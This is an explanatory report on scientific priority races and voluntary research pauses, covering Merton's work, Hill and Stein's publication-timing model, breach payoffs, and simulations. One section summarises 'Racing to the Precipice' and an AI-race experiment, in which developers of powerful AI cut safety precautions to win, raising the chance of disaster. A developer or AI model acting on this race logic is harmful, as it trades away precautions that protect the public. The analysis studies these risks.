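# Priority races and voluntary restraint in science

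## Credit for being first and what voluntary restraint means

In a priority race, two or more research teams compete to be the first to publish or announce the same result. The winner gets priority, which is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists have fought over priority for centuries. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over which of them had invented calculus. In the 1980s, Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier disputed the discovery of HIV so fiercely that the American and French governments had to negotiate a settlement. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein recount both disputes in *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

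Scientists occasionally practice voluntary restraint, meaning that they hold back from work, or from announcing it, without a law that compels them. In the 1970s, for example, biologists refrained from experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) while experts worked out safety guidelines, though no federal statute required them to. Such restraint can conflict with the race for priority, because a team that waits may lose the credit to another team.

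### How science pays its workers

A university scientist usually earns the same salary in the short run whether or not an experiment works or a rival gets there first, though there are exceptions, such as the cash bonuses that Chinese universities have paid for papers. A discovery instead changes the scientist's standing. Hill and Stein describe credit as the currency of a scientific career, since it builds the reputation that later brings funding, promotion and prizes.

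In *The Economics of Science*, a set of graduate lecture slides, Stein ties this arrangement to the nature of basic research, which yields knowledge that has no obvious commercial value and is hard to protect with property rights. A mathematician who proves a theorem cannot charge people for using it. In a passage Stein quotes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's classic 1957 account, a scientist's property in a discovery is reduced to "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it. Others can only recognise what they have seen, so an unpublished result earns its discoverer no recognition, and it is worth much less once a competitor publishes the same finding.

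The salaries of young biologists give some idea of how much researchers value the chance to publish. Scott Stern's 2004 study, as Stein summarises it, surveyed postdoctoral researchers with several job offers and compared the pay and scientific freedom in each. Comparing offers made to the same person controls for differences in talent. The postdocs accepted about 20% less pay in exchange for more freedom, such as permission to publish discoveries and continue their own projects. Because the figure covers several freedoms together, it can't be used to work out how much pay they gave up for the chance to be first.

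A research team is scooped when another team working on the same result publishes first. The scoop penalty is the share of credit the scooped team loses, usually counted in citations. Researchers believe it is considerably larger than citation records show.

### Multiple discoveries

A race requires at least two teams working on the same problem, which happens often. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) assembled 264 such cases, the figure that Stein cites. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the historical record holds thousands. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and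 enough investigators work on the problem.

Few scientists stay calm when they learn that their best work is a rediscovery. Merton collected their reactions from letters, diaries and biographies. His rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a great scientist cared little for priority, the same biography will probably soon describe the scientist deep in a priority dispute. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Ernest Jones had written that such questions merely bored him. In *Behavior patterns of scientists*, Merton (1968) pointed out the same concern in James Watson's account of the discovery of the structure of DNA, where Watson writes openly about wanting to defeat a champion rival and win a Nobel Prize.

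Merton attributed this to science as an institution rather than to bad character. Science prizes both originality and humility, so scientists want recognition and are embarrassed to be caught wanting it. He thought secrecy early in a project, fierce quarrels over credit and a stream of premature papers were "normal responses to a badly integrated institution". In 1828, followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon were already complaining that fear of a competitor made men of science work "in haste and isolation" on problems that needed deliberation and help.

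Merton's evidence is a large collection of anecdotes, mostly about famous men, and he was looking for disputes when he gathered it. It shows that many scientists care intensely about being first. It is much weaker evidence of how often that wish changes what a laboratory does, although Merton mentions one survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as a motive for their work more often than anything except personal curiosity.

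Multiple discoveries provide the most natural excuse for abandoning restraint, because if somebody else will get the result anyway, a team that abstains gives up the credit and prevents nothing. But Merton added a caveat that weakens this excuse. Historians seldom know how many people tried and failed to make a discovery, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before one of them is likely to solve it in a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number far enough, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was criticizing stingy grant policy, but the same reasoning suggests that a pause kept by most of the able teams could cause a real delay, even if one or two teams defect.

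### The case for rewarding priority

Giving credit for priority can reasonably be defended. The simplest argument is that scientists who get credit only by publishing before others have a strong reason to disclose their findings promptly, whereas a company with a trade secret has a strong reason to keep it hidden. Stein adds that competition for priority may make researchers work harder and may speed up discovery.

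A second argument for rewarding priority is that it tends to spread teams across problems. If everyone who solved a problem received the same credit, regardless of who finished first, scientists would have little reason to avoid popular problems. When the first team takes most of the credit, a sixth team joining a popular problem has poor odds, so some people will prefer a less promising question with fewer competitors. In a 1994 paper that Stein summarises, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David urged their profession to study both the incentives to disclose and the allocation of scientists across questions. For decades, economists had mostly asked whether society spends enough on basic research.

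Scientists spread out across problems only partially, since promising problems still draw crowds. Merton thought this duplication could be useful. He conceded that a second team may well be wasted on a routine problem, but argued that extra teams on a hard one raise the chance that anyone succeeds. Several independent reports of a finding also make other scientists more likely to notice it, and they help confirm it. He supposed that each kind of problem has a best amount of duplication, but admitted that he had not worked out how to calculate it.

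This defence seems sound for most of science, though Stein leaves open whether the premium for being first is too large or too small. It does less to justify racing during a pause, because the argument from disclosure rests on the premise that earlier is better. A field that agrees to a pause has judged that, for one kind of work and for now, earlier is not better, yet the incentive to be first remains. Any attempt to weaken that incentive has to preserve the prompt publication that priority encourages everywhere else.

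### What a moratorium is

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission during its 1997 deliberations on human cloning, Cook-Deegan found only one definition of "moratorium" in the Oxford English Dictionary, a legal authorisation for a debtor to postpone payment. People now use the word for any pause. Some moratoria suspend an activity until somebody has completed an analysis or written some rules, and Cook-Deegan gives the recombinant DNA pause as the classic example. Others are bans that people don't want to call bans.

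Cook-Deegan's example of the disguised ban is American policy on fetal research. Congress wrote its restrictions into laws that authorised or funded the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. Such laws expire, so the restrictions looked temporary. Cook-Deegan says that legislators plainly intended a permanent ban on federal money for controversial experiments, and knew that the research would go on with private money. Something similar happened with in vitro fertilisation. Federal rules allowed funding only after review by a particular ethics board, and when the board went out of existence around 1980 nobody replaced it. Private clinics carried on. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed that the lack of funding had taken away the government's most direct means of influencing the field. A pause that binds only some researchers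 in a field may mostly change who does the work.

In the narrow sense useful for discussing priority races, a moratorium is an agreed pause on a kind of research, in principle temporary. A good test is whether anyone can say what would end it. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee announced that it would "not at present" entertain proposals to make inheritable changes to human DNA, which left room for a change of mind, while German law made such changes a crime. A true pause delays competing scientists, and if every team observes it, no team loses its place. Giving up the discovery for good, as a disguised ban requires, is a far larger sacrifice and presumably harder to secure by agreement.

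The line between voluntary and compulsory restraint is also unclear. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA were not a statute, but a laboratory that depended on NIH grants risked losing them if it ignored the guidelines.

Agreements also differ in whether researchers promise not to do an experiment or not to publish one they have already done. A promise not to do an experiment is hard for outsiders to check because the work happens in private, and a team that complies can lose the discovery altogether to a rival that does not. A team that promises not to publish has a result but no public claim to it, which is uncomfortable if it believes competitors are close. However, a breach of this promise is obvious when the paper appears.

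The mildest request is to keep a finding from the press or the public until reviewers or a safety committee have finished with it. This usually means a delay of a few weeks or months, which can be as long as the winner's entire lead in a close race. Stein describes a race between two American groups working on the same immune-system protein, in which the winner's structure became public five weeks before the loser's.

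A breach is doing or announcing something that violates an agreed rule or pause. A researcher who commits one may expect to lose reputation, funding, publication or, where a law applies, liberty. Reputation may matter more in science than in most trades. Merton cites a study of American psychologists in which the especially productive ones were more likely than others to care about the opinions of outstanding colleagues around the world, and less likely to care about those of local colleagues. The people who give credit for a discovery are thus largely the same people who can disapprove of how someone made it.

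### How a race can break restraint

Fear that a rival will not wait may be enough on its own to break voluntary restraint. Two teams can both prefer that neither run an experiment, yet both run it, because each would rather break the restraint than lose and suspects that the other has already started. Secrecy makes this worse, since a silent competitor could be either waiting or working. How readily such suspicion leads to a breach depends on the payoffs, which modellers have worked out in some detail.

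A researcher might also break a voluntary restraint because the recognition could outlast the censure. Recognition in Merton's sense is given for producing a result, whether or not the discoverer kept the rules. Someone who expects an unpleasant year followed by a permanent place in the textbooks might accept that trade-off. It stops being attractive if journals refuse the paper and colleagues refuse the credit, because the researcher then loses the recognition that motivated the breach. So this incentive depends a good deal on how a field responds to a breach, and on how researchers expect it to respond.

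A race can also weaken restraint without anyone deciding to break a rule. The date a rival might publish acts as a deadline, and ethical or safety review takes time. In a memoir that Stein quotes, the geneticist Svante Pääbo described the dilemma of a team that makes itself "vulnerable to being beaten to the press" by doing every analysis needed for the complete story. Waiting for a committee's approval carries the same risk. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that NIH's committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan calls the violation inadvertent.

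Finally, a rival's breach can serve as an excuse. Once one team has published, the others can argue that the harm is done and that further waiting only punishes the people who kept their word. They will sometimes be right, for instance if the worry was that the information would spread, but not if each new experiment carries its own risk. Merton noticed a related habit in old priority disputes, where scientists accused of taking an idea often accused their accusers in return, as Newton did with Robert Hooke.

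These routes are easier to separate in theory than in practice. A researcher who blames a rival may have wanted the credit all along, and case histories seldom settle the point. The evidence below therefore begins with models, which isolate one motive at a time, followed by simulations and laboratory games about competing researchers. Publication records and a survey then provide measures of the scoop penalty and of haste, and China's cash bonuses for papers allow a comparison of ways to pay scientists. The case histories cover recombinant DNA, bird flu, human embryo editing and AI laboratories. The last part covers attempts to weaken the race: journals' promises to scooped authors, dated preprints (papers that researchers post publicly before peer review), joint announcements by rivals, and the 2024 call not to create mirror-image bacteria.

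## Models of a race to publish first

Since about 1980, economists have modelled how firms behave when they race to make the same invention. Hill and Stein (2025) adapted the idea to academic science in *Race to the Bottom*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In their model, as in an earlier one by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, scientists choose when to publish. Waiting improves a result but makes it more likely that someone else will publish first. Hill and Stein also let scientists choose how hard to try to get into each race.

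### When to stop and publish

In Hill and Stein's model, two equally able scientists have the same idea, and neither earns credit until she publishes. Each first spends time and money trying to get the project started, and may fail. For a structural biologist, who works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, this stage means growing a usable crystal of the protein, largely by trial and error. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to develop the work before publishing, a period called maturation.

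Projects differ in their potential, the acclaim that a perfect version would bring. Quality is the share of that potential the scientist achieves. It rises with maturation, quickly at first and then more slowly. The value of a published result is its potential multiplied by its quality. The first team to publish receives a share *a* of that value and the second team a smaller share *b*. Many earlier models gave the second team nothing, but Hill and Stein give it some credit because scooped teams receive some in practice.

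Suppose a scientist knows she has no competitor. More work improves the paper but delays the reward, and she discounts later rewards at an annual rate *r*. She should publish once the paper's quality is growing no faster than *r*. If *r* is 5%, she publishes when growth in quality has slowed to 5% a year.

Now add a possible rival. The scientist can't see whether the rival got started, or when. She thinks there is a probability *g* that the rival is in the race, and she believes that the rival's starting date could fall anywhere within *D* years of her own, before or after. In the article's appendix, Hill and Stein show that both scientists will then publish when the growth of quality has slowed to

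r + g(a − b) / (D × [2a − g(a − b)])

The second term acts like an addition to the discount rate. It is the rate at which her expected credit falls while she keeps working, because the rival could finish first in any extra week she takes.

To illustrate its size with invented numbers, suppose the discount rate is 5%, *D* is one year, and the rival is 90% likely to be in the race. If second place loses 21% of the credit, the citation loss that Hill and Stein (2025) measured in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, each scientist publishes while quality is still growing by about 15% a year. If scientists instead believe that second place loses 59%, as they did according to a Kellogg Insight article that iSchools quotes, that belief alone makes each publish earlier, while quality is still growing by about 41% a year.

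The extra term disappears if first and second place earn the same credit, if no rival can enter, or if the starting dates could be so far apart that a short delay hardly matters. If the starting dates are too close together, the formula stops working. It would have both scientists publish almost immediately, with nearly worthless results, and either would do better to work longer, betting that the other never started. In that case no single publication date is stable for both of them.

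Hill and Stein also consider a planner who cares about knowledge but not about who produces it. This planner would let the work mature for exactly as long as a scientist without a competitor does, so all of the hurry that competition causes in the model is wasteful. That conclusion assumes that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. Society might want some results sooner than a scientist without a competitor would deliver them, for instance during an epidemic.

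### Why the most promising projects are the most rushed

In the model, a project's potential doesn't affect how long a scientist working alone would spend on it, because higher potential raises the reward for publishing now and the reward for publishing next year in the same proportion. That scientist would spend as long on an obscure protein as on a famous one. In the model, important work is rushed only because it attracts competitors.

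Those competitors enter in the first stage, when each scientist invests in trying to start a project until another dollar would raise her expected credit by less than a dollar. A project with more potential justifies a larger investment for both her and her rival, so both are more likely to get started. This raises *g*, which leads both to publish sooner and do worse work.

In Hill and Stein's model, a promising project always attracts more investment than a dull one, even though crowding reduces its appeal. They prove this by contradiction. Suppose the promising project attracted no more investment than the dull one. Then it would be no more competitive, so its scientists would have no extra reason to hurry, and each could expect at least as large a share of the credit. Since the project is also worth more, every scientist would want to invest more in it, which contradicts the assumption.

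According to Hill and Stein, the result applies to other fields only under certain conditions. Researchers must be able to tell in advance which projects are promising, and they must agree on them. That is easier when everyone has the same list of unsolved proteins than when the aim is to open a new line of inquiry. Researchers must also be worse off if they lose the race, and quality must come from steady effort. If a good result depends on a lucky breakthrough, hurrying may do less damage. Hill and Stein test the predictions with records of protein structures and a survey of several fields.

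One way to slow the race, the model suggests, is to make the credit for first and second place more equal, which lengthens maturation. But in a 2021 review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette notes that Hill and Stein concluded in the working paper that equal credit might do more harm than good if the total amount of credit is fixed. A scientist who turns out to have no rival gets the first-place share, so moving credit from first place to second makes starting the project less attractive.

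The other remedy is to end the race early by letting the first team to start finish undisturbed. Structural biologists once did this without any law. Scientists would announce that they had crystallised a protein, and others usually left them to solve its structure. Hill and Stein report that the custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and the supply of unsolved structures shrank, and that structural biologists are now secretive about what they are working on. Ouellette cautions that protecting the first team can shut out a better one.

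### Two teams that agree to wait

Hill and Stein's model doesn't include promises, so this report uses a simpler example of its own to show when scientists will break a promise. The only numbers the example takes from other work are the two estimates of the scoop penalty.

Two equally fast teams agree to pause work on the same result. Whoever publishes first earns 1 unit of credit, and the other earns 1 − *p*, where *p* is the scoop penalty. A team that breaks the agreement loses *c* units. If both wait, each has an even chance of publishing first after the pause. If only one breaks the agreement, that team is certain to publish first.

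| | The other team waits | The other team breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **This team waits** | 1 − p/2 | 1 − p |
| **This team breaks the agreement** | 1 − c | 1 − p/2 − c |

If the other team waits, a team gets 1 − *c* by breaking the agreement and 1 − *p*/2 by waiting, so it does better by breaking when *c* is below *p*/2. If the other team breaks the agreement, a team gets 1 − *p*/2 − *c* by breaking it too and 1 − *p* by waiting, so the threshold is the same. When *c* is below *p*/2, each team therefore does better by breaking the agreement whatever its rival does. Both break it, and each ends up with *c* less than if both had waited. Trust and reassurance don't help in this version, because a team gains by breaking the agreement even when it is certain that its rival will keep it.

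The threshold is 0.295 with the penalty that scientists expect, *p* = 0.59, and 0.105 with the measured penalty, *p* = 0.21. Suppose a team loses 0.2 by breaking the agreement. If it believes in the larger penalty, it expects a payoff of 0.8 from breaking the agreement and 0.705 from waiting, so it breaks the agreement. If it believes in the smaller penalty, the expected payoff from waiting rises to 0.895, so it waits. For any loss from a breach between 0.105 and 0.295, telling scientists the measured penalty would be enough to make them keep the agreement, provided they believed it and the measurement applied to their race.

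### More than two teams

Now suppose *n* equally fast teams agree to wait. The first to publish gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *p*, where *p* is the scoop penalty. If all of them wait, each has a one in *n* chance of coming first, so its expected payoff is 1 − *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*. A team that breaks the agreement alone still gets 1 − *c*, so it gains by doing so when *c* is below *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*. This limit rises with the number of teams, from half of the scoop penalty with two teams to three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten.

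Once one team has broken the agreement, a second team that breaks it has an even chance of first place and loses *c*. Its expected payoff is 1 − *p*/2 − *c*, compared with 1 − *p* if it keeps waiting, so it breaks the agreement only if *c* is below *p*/2. When *c* lies between *p*/2 and *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*, the stable outcome is that exactly one team breaks the agreement. With four teams and *p* = 0.21, that happens when *c* is between 0.105 and 0.1575. The same reasoning gives the number of teams that break the agreement for every other value of *c*.

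| Number of the four teams that break the agreement | Cost of breach if p = 0.21 | Cost of breach if p = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | below 0.0525 | below 0.1475 |
| Three | 0.0525 to 0.07 | 0.1475 to 0.197 |
| Two | 0.07 to 0.105 | 0.197 to 0.295 |
| One | 0.105 to 0.1575 | 0.295 to 0.4425 |
| None | above 0.1575 | above 0.4425 |

If one team breaks ranks while the others hold back, it is therefore not necessarily less scrupulous than they are. The teams in the example are identical, and nothing in the example determines which one will do so. Each would rather break ranks than be beaten by a team that does, so in practice two might break ranks at once, or all might hesitate.

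Of the cases the example leaves out, a permanent ban would change the result most. In the example, everyone can publish after the pause, so a team that waits gives up only the certainty of being first. If the pause never ends, a team that waits gets nothing, and a team that breaks it alone gains whenever *c* is below 1. With the measured scoop penalty, the cost needed to deter one of two teams rises almost tenfold, from 0.105 to 1.

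Real teams also differ in speed. A team with a probability *q* of winning after the pause expects 1 − *p*(1 − *q*) if everyone waits, so it gains by a breach when *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*). A cost of a tenth of the scoop penalty is enough to deter a team with a 90% chance of winning, but a team with a 10% chance needs a cost nine times as large. Slower teams therefore have the strongest reason to start early, if doing so can really put them ahead.

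The example treats *c* as a fixed and certain penalty. A breach might instead go unnoticed, or colleagues might punish the first breach severely and barely react to the fifth. If the penalty falls as more teams break the agreement, one breach can lead to others that would not occur under the table's payoffs. The teams in the example also meet only once and care only about credit, while real scientists deal with one another again and may fear the harm that the pause is meant to prevent.

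Both values of the scoop penalty *p* come from citations to ordinary protein structures. A spectacular first, such as the birth of a gene-edited baby, may bring fame that the runner-up doesn't share. In that case *p* could be close to 1, and the cost needed to keep two teams from racing would be close to one half.

### Racing when carelessness can cause a disaster

In the waiting example, a breach harms others only through its effect on credit. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added the possibility of a disaster in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They modeled teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence, and suggested that the model applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

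Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity has much the same effect as the scoop penalty in the waiting example.

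Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, which matters more to it when enmity, *e*, is high. But it also makes its project more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Below complete safety, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the winner's safety level.

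Armstrong and colleagues then compare three states of knowledge about the teams' skill, with results that surprised them. For two teams with full enmity and a maximum skill of 2, their formulas give a zero probability of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everybody knows everybody's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

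Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their detailed results support only part of that. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity is low and skill counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 0.5, the formulas give a 50% probability of disaster under ignorance, 78% when each team knows only its own skill, and 67% when each team knows every team's skill. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill counts for a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

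This result is sometimes used as an argument for secrecy, but the information in the model concerns how good the teams are, and the teams have no agreement to keep. Knowing that a rival is close to the result may well increase the temptation to hurry, and Hill and Stein's formula has the same implication when rivals start at about the same time. Inspections could instead show whether a rival is observing a pause. If they revealed breaches without revealing progress, they could make breaches less attractive without increasing the pressure to hurry, so *Racing to the Precipice* gives no reason to avoid them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust. They recommend reducing enmity through shared discoveries and joint projects, and suggest that coordinated teams might agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

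Despite its precise formulas, the model is rough. It assumes that all teams feel the same enmity towards one another, that safety and speed trade off one for one, and that teams move at once to the stable outcome, with no time to watch one another and react. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge most of these simplifications and present the paper as a source of insight. The model's percentages are useful only for comparing different sets of assumptions.

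### Breaches without rivalry

A team might also break an agreement because it thinks the others are wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which every member wants only the common good and any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the value of the prize.

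In the main example, each scientist's error in estimating the value of the step follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true value is −1, so nobody should take the step. A single scientist goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four scientists and about 82% with ten. The errors matter much less when the step is a good one, because a few overcautious scientists can't stop another from taking it.

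The paper's model includes no credit for being first, but it can be extended to do so. Suppose that each of five scientists would gain credit worth 0.5 by going ahead, and therefore acts whenever their estimate is above −0.5. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step rises from 58% to 84%. This calculation is not in the paper, but Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point in words. They observe that scientists win honours and prizes through claims to originality and precedence, and that the risk from the curse in science may be greater now than ever.

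Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Scientists can pool their evidence before anyone acts. A scientist who can't consult the others can estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful, and so set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone scientist to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. A group can also agree to follow a majority vote, even when some members disagree with the result. The paper cites the 1974 agreement to pause recombinant DNA research as an example of a group settling a question jointly.

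If only those able to do the work may vote on whether to proceed, the electorate leaves out people who decided years ago that the work was a bad idea and never acquired the skills. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this might skew a vote towards going ahead. They also apply their argument to plans that need everybody's participation, which a single pessimist can spoil. A pause that ends only when all parties agree could therefore last too long because one party can decide the outcome, which is also why an informal pause ends too soon.

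The strongest objection is that many past advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that universal conformity would have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, takes up this point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards action did some good. Their reply is reasonable but hard to test. It also makes their advice depend on whether a given field is already too cautious, which can't be determined from the model. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another online response, objects to treating the curse as a defect of every group. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, since a scientist who corrects for being the most optimistic avoids the curse.

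### Telling the explanations apart

In these models, a lone breach can have two explanations. In the four-team example, one of several identical teams breaks ranks because it wants the credit and the consequences are mild enough. Under the unilateralist's curse, the scientist who breaks ranks is the one with the most favourable estimate of the benefits, and the desire for credit plays no part. Both cases look the same to an outsider, and the scientist will probably offer the same public defence. Harsher consequences for a breach or a smaller scoop penalty would deter the team that wants credit. Shared evidence and a binding vote would help with an honest mistake, but a team that expects to gain from a breach has little reason to accept the outcome of a vote.

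Models can't show how often either motive operates, or how large the cost of breach is in practice. Citation records provide an estimate of *p*, but scientists can only guess at *c* before they act. Models also can't show that real people respond to incentives as the formulas require. Researchers have studied this last question with simulated populations of scientists and with experiments in which volunteers compete for money.

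## Simulations and laboratory games about competing researchers

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people gather less evidence when someone else might reach the answer first. In a computer game, 260 students at Arizona State University guessed whether yellow or blue was more common in each grid of 25 covered tiles. They could uncover as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but each tile took time. If the first seven tiles were six yellow and one blue, for example, yellow would be the majority colour in about 88% of the grids that could begin that way.

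Some students played alone for 20 minutes, gaining 15 cents for each correct guess and losing 15 cents for each wrong one. Others raced against the recorded guesses of an earlier student who had played alone. If that rival had already guessed a grid correctly, a later guess on it neither earned nor lost money. If the rival had guessed wrongly, the grid paid as usual.

In the basic version of the game, students in a race uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students playing alone (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their guesses were about 7 percentage points less accurate (3 to 11). The journal accepted the study plan before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, which left them little room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. A small weakness is that assignment to the two groups wasn't fully random, because a student raced only if an earlier player was available to race against.

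Half of the 260 students played a version in which they had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so racers could try to win by calculating faster instead of guessing on less evidence. Racers in this version solved the problems no more quickly than students playing alone, but they still uncovered about three fewer tiles and were about 7 points less accurate. Other experiments, and a pilot of this one with 47 students, had found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suspect that guessing early is less tiring than calculating faster. If they are right, priority races are most likely to make scientists work harder where cutting corners is difficult.

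### How harsh the game is

The game penalizes coming second more than science usually does. Tiokhin and Derex's formulas imply that a student who guesses second, with the same evidence, loses a share of the expected reward equal to the rival's accuracy. Against a rival who is right 80% of the time, the scoop penalty is 80%, far above the 21% that Hill and Stein measured. The game also penalizes errors more, since a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains. Scientists are rewarded at publication and penalized for a false finding only later, if ever. The large scoop penalty probably exaggerates haste and the large penalty for error probably reduces it, so the 7-point loss of accuracy can't be taken as an estimate for a real field.

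The formulas also imply that a player whose rival guesses after only a few tiles does best to uncover many, because the rival will often be wrong and a wrong answer leaves the reward unclaimed. A careful scientist can count on this only if colleagues withhold credit for a first answer until they know it is correct.

Students in the race competed against recordings of people who had felt no competitive pressure, so their rivals could not respond when they hurried. Two live competitors might push each other to go even faster, as they do in Hill and Stein's model.

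*Decisions from experience* (2020), a separate experiment, also found that people searched less under competition, and the drop was larger. Its 277 participants could sample options before choosing among them. They took 14 samples on average when searching alone and 4 under competition, and their choices under competition were worse overall. The study also reasonably suggests that, once search costs are counted, a short search may be efficient for someone with a competitor.

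### Small samples in a simulated field

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated how habits spread through a research field over many years, which a 20-minute game can't show. In an earlier conference abstract, *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (2019), they described simulated scientists who compete to be the first to get a statistically significant result. Each scientist has a habitual sample size. Larger samples give a study more statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but they take longer to collect and leave rivals more time to publish.

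In the simulation, each new generation of scientists tends to copy the habits of those who earned the most credit. Small samples therefore spread without anyone deciding to be careless, if the scientists who use them do well.

When Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan rewarded priority in a simulation, the population of researchers evolved towards smaller samples, and the average study became less informative and less reliable. More intense competition made this worse.

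Smaller samples make published findings less reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are true, and 5% of the false ideas look true by chance, producing 40 false positives. If the studies have 80% power, they also detect 160 true effects, so one positive finding in five is false. If smaller samples cut power to 30%, the false positive rate is still 5%, but the studies detect only 60 true effects, so two in five positive findings are false.

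### Which reforms helped in the simulation

Giving more credit to scientists who publish second weakened the effect of competition, and so did raising the start-up costs of each study. Credit for second place, which some journals now offer as scoop protection, reduces the loss from taking longer. Start-up costs discourage running many small studies because each one needs its own preparation. If each subject takes a day to test and there are no start-up costs, a scientist can run five studies of 20 people in the time that one study of 100 takes. If every study also needs 100 days of preparation, the small study takes 120 days and the large one 200, so a scientist who runs the large study gives up fewer than two small ones instead of five.

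Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan name preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before collecting data, as a useful start-up cost. By the same reasoning, they warn that faster journal decisions could unintentionally encourage poorer research. Waiting for an ethics or safety committee is also a start-up cost, and it might have a similar benefit if every team has to wait. If only the scrupulous teams wait, they are at a disadvantage, and a simulated population would imitate the teams that don't.

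Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* quotes Tiokhin as saying that reforms such as scoop protection help but are "not sufficient to incentivize high-quality research". Even if second place earned as much credit as first, scientists could still gain by running many cheap, small studies. Equal credit would also weaken the incentive to choose unanswered questions.

Rewarding negative results, a popular reform, backfired in the simulations. Tiokhin explains why in a blog post about the paper, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* The simulated scientists received the same reward whatever the statistical power of their study. When negative results were well rewarded, their best strategy was to run small studies, which often missed real effects, and publish the negative results. This finding depends on the assumption that rewards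 don't vary with power. A journal that accepted negative results only from large studies would not create the same incentive.

Tiokhin also reports that a peer reviewer found the two major results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The reviewer has a point about priority. If larger samples take time and lost time means lost credit, selection is bound to favour smaller samples. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan claim only that the simulation confirms the logical coherence of scoop protection. But they were surprised by the harm from rewarding negative results, and that finding is a better reason to have built the simulation.

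### Races with a choice between safe and unsafe work

Rushing in the tile game reduces only accuracy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a preprint, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave players a choice between speed and safety. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person representing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected total of nine rounds.

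The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers kept their small earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

The table gives one player's expected earnings, in points, for three patterns of play in a race of exactly nine rounds under these rules.

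| Pattern of play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| This player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

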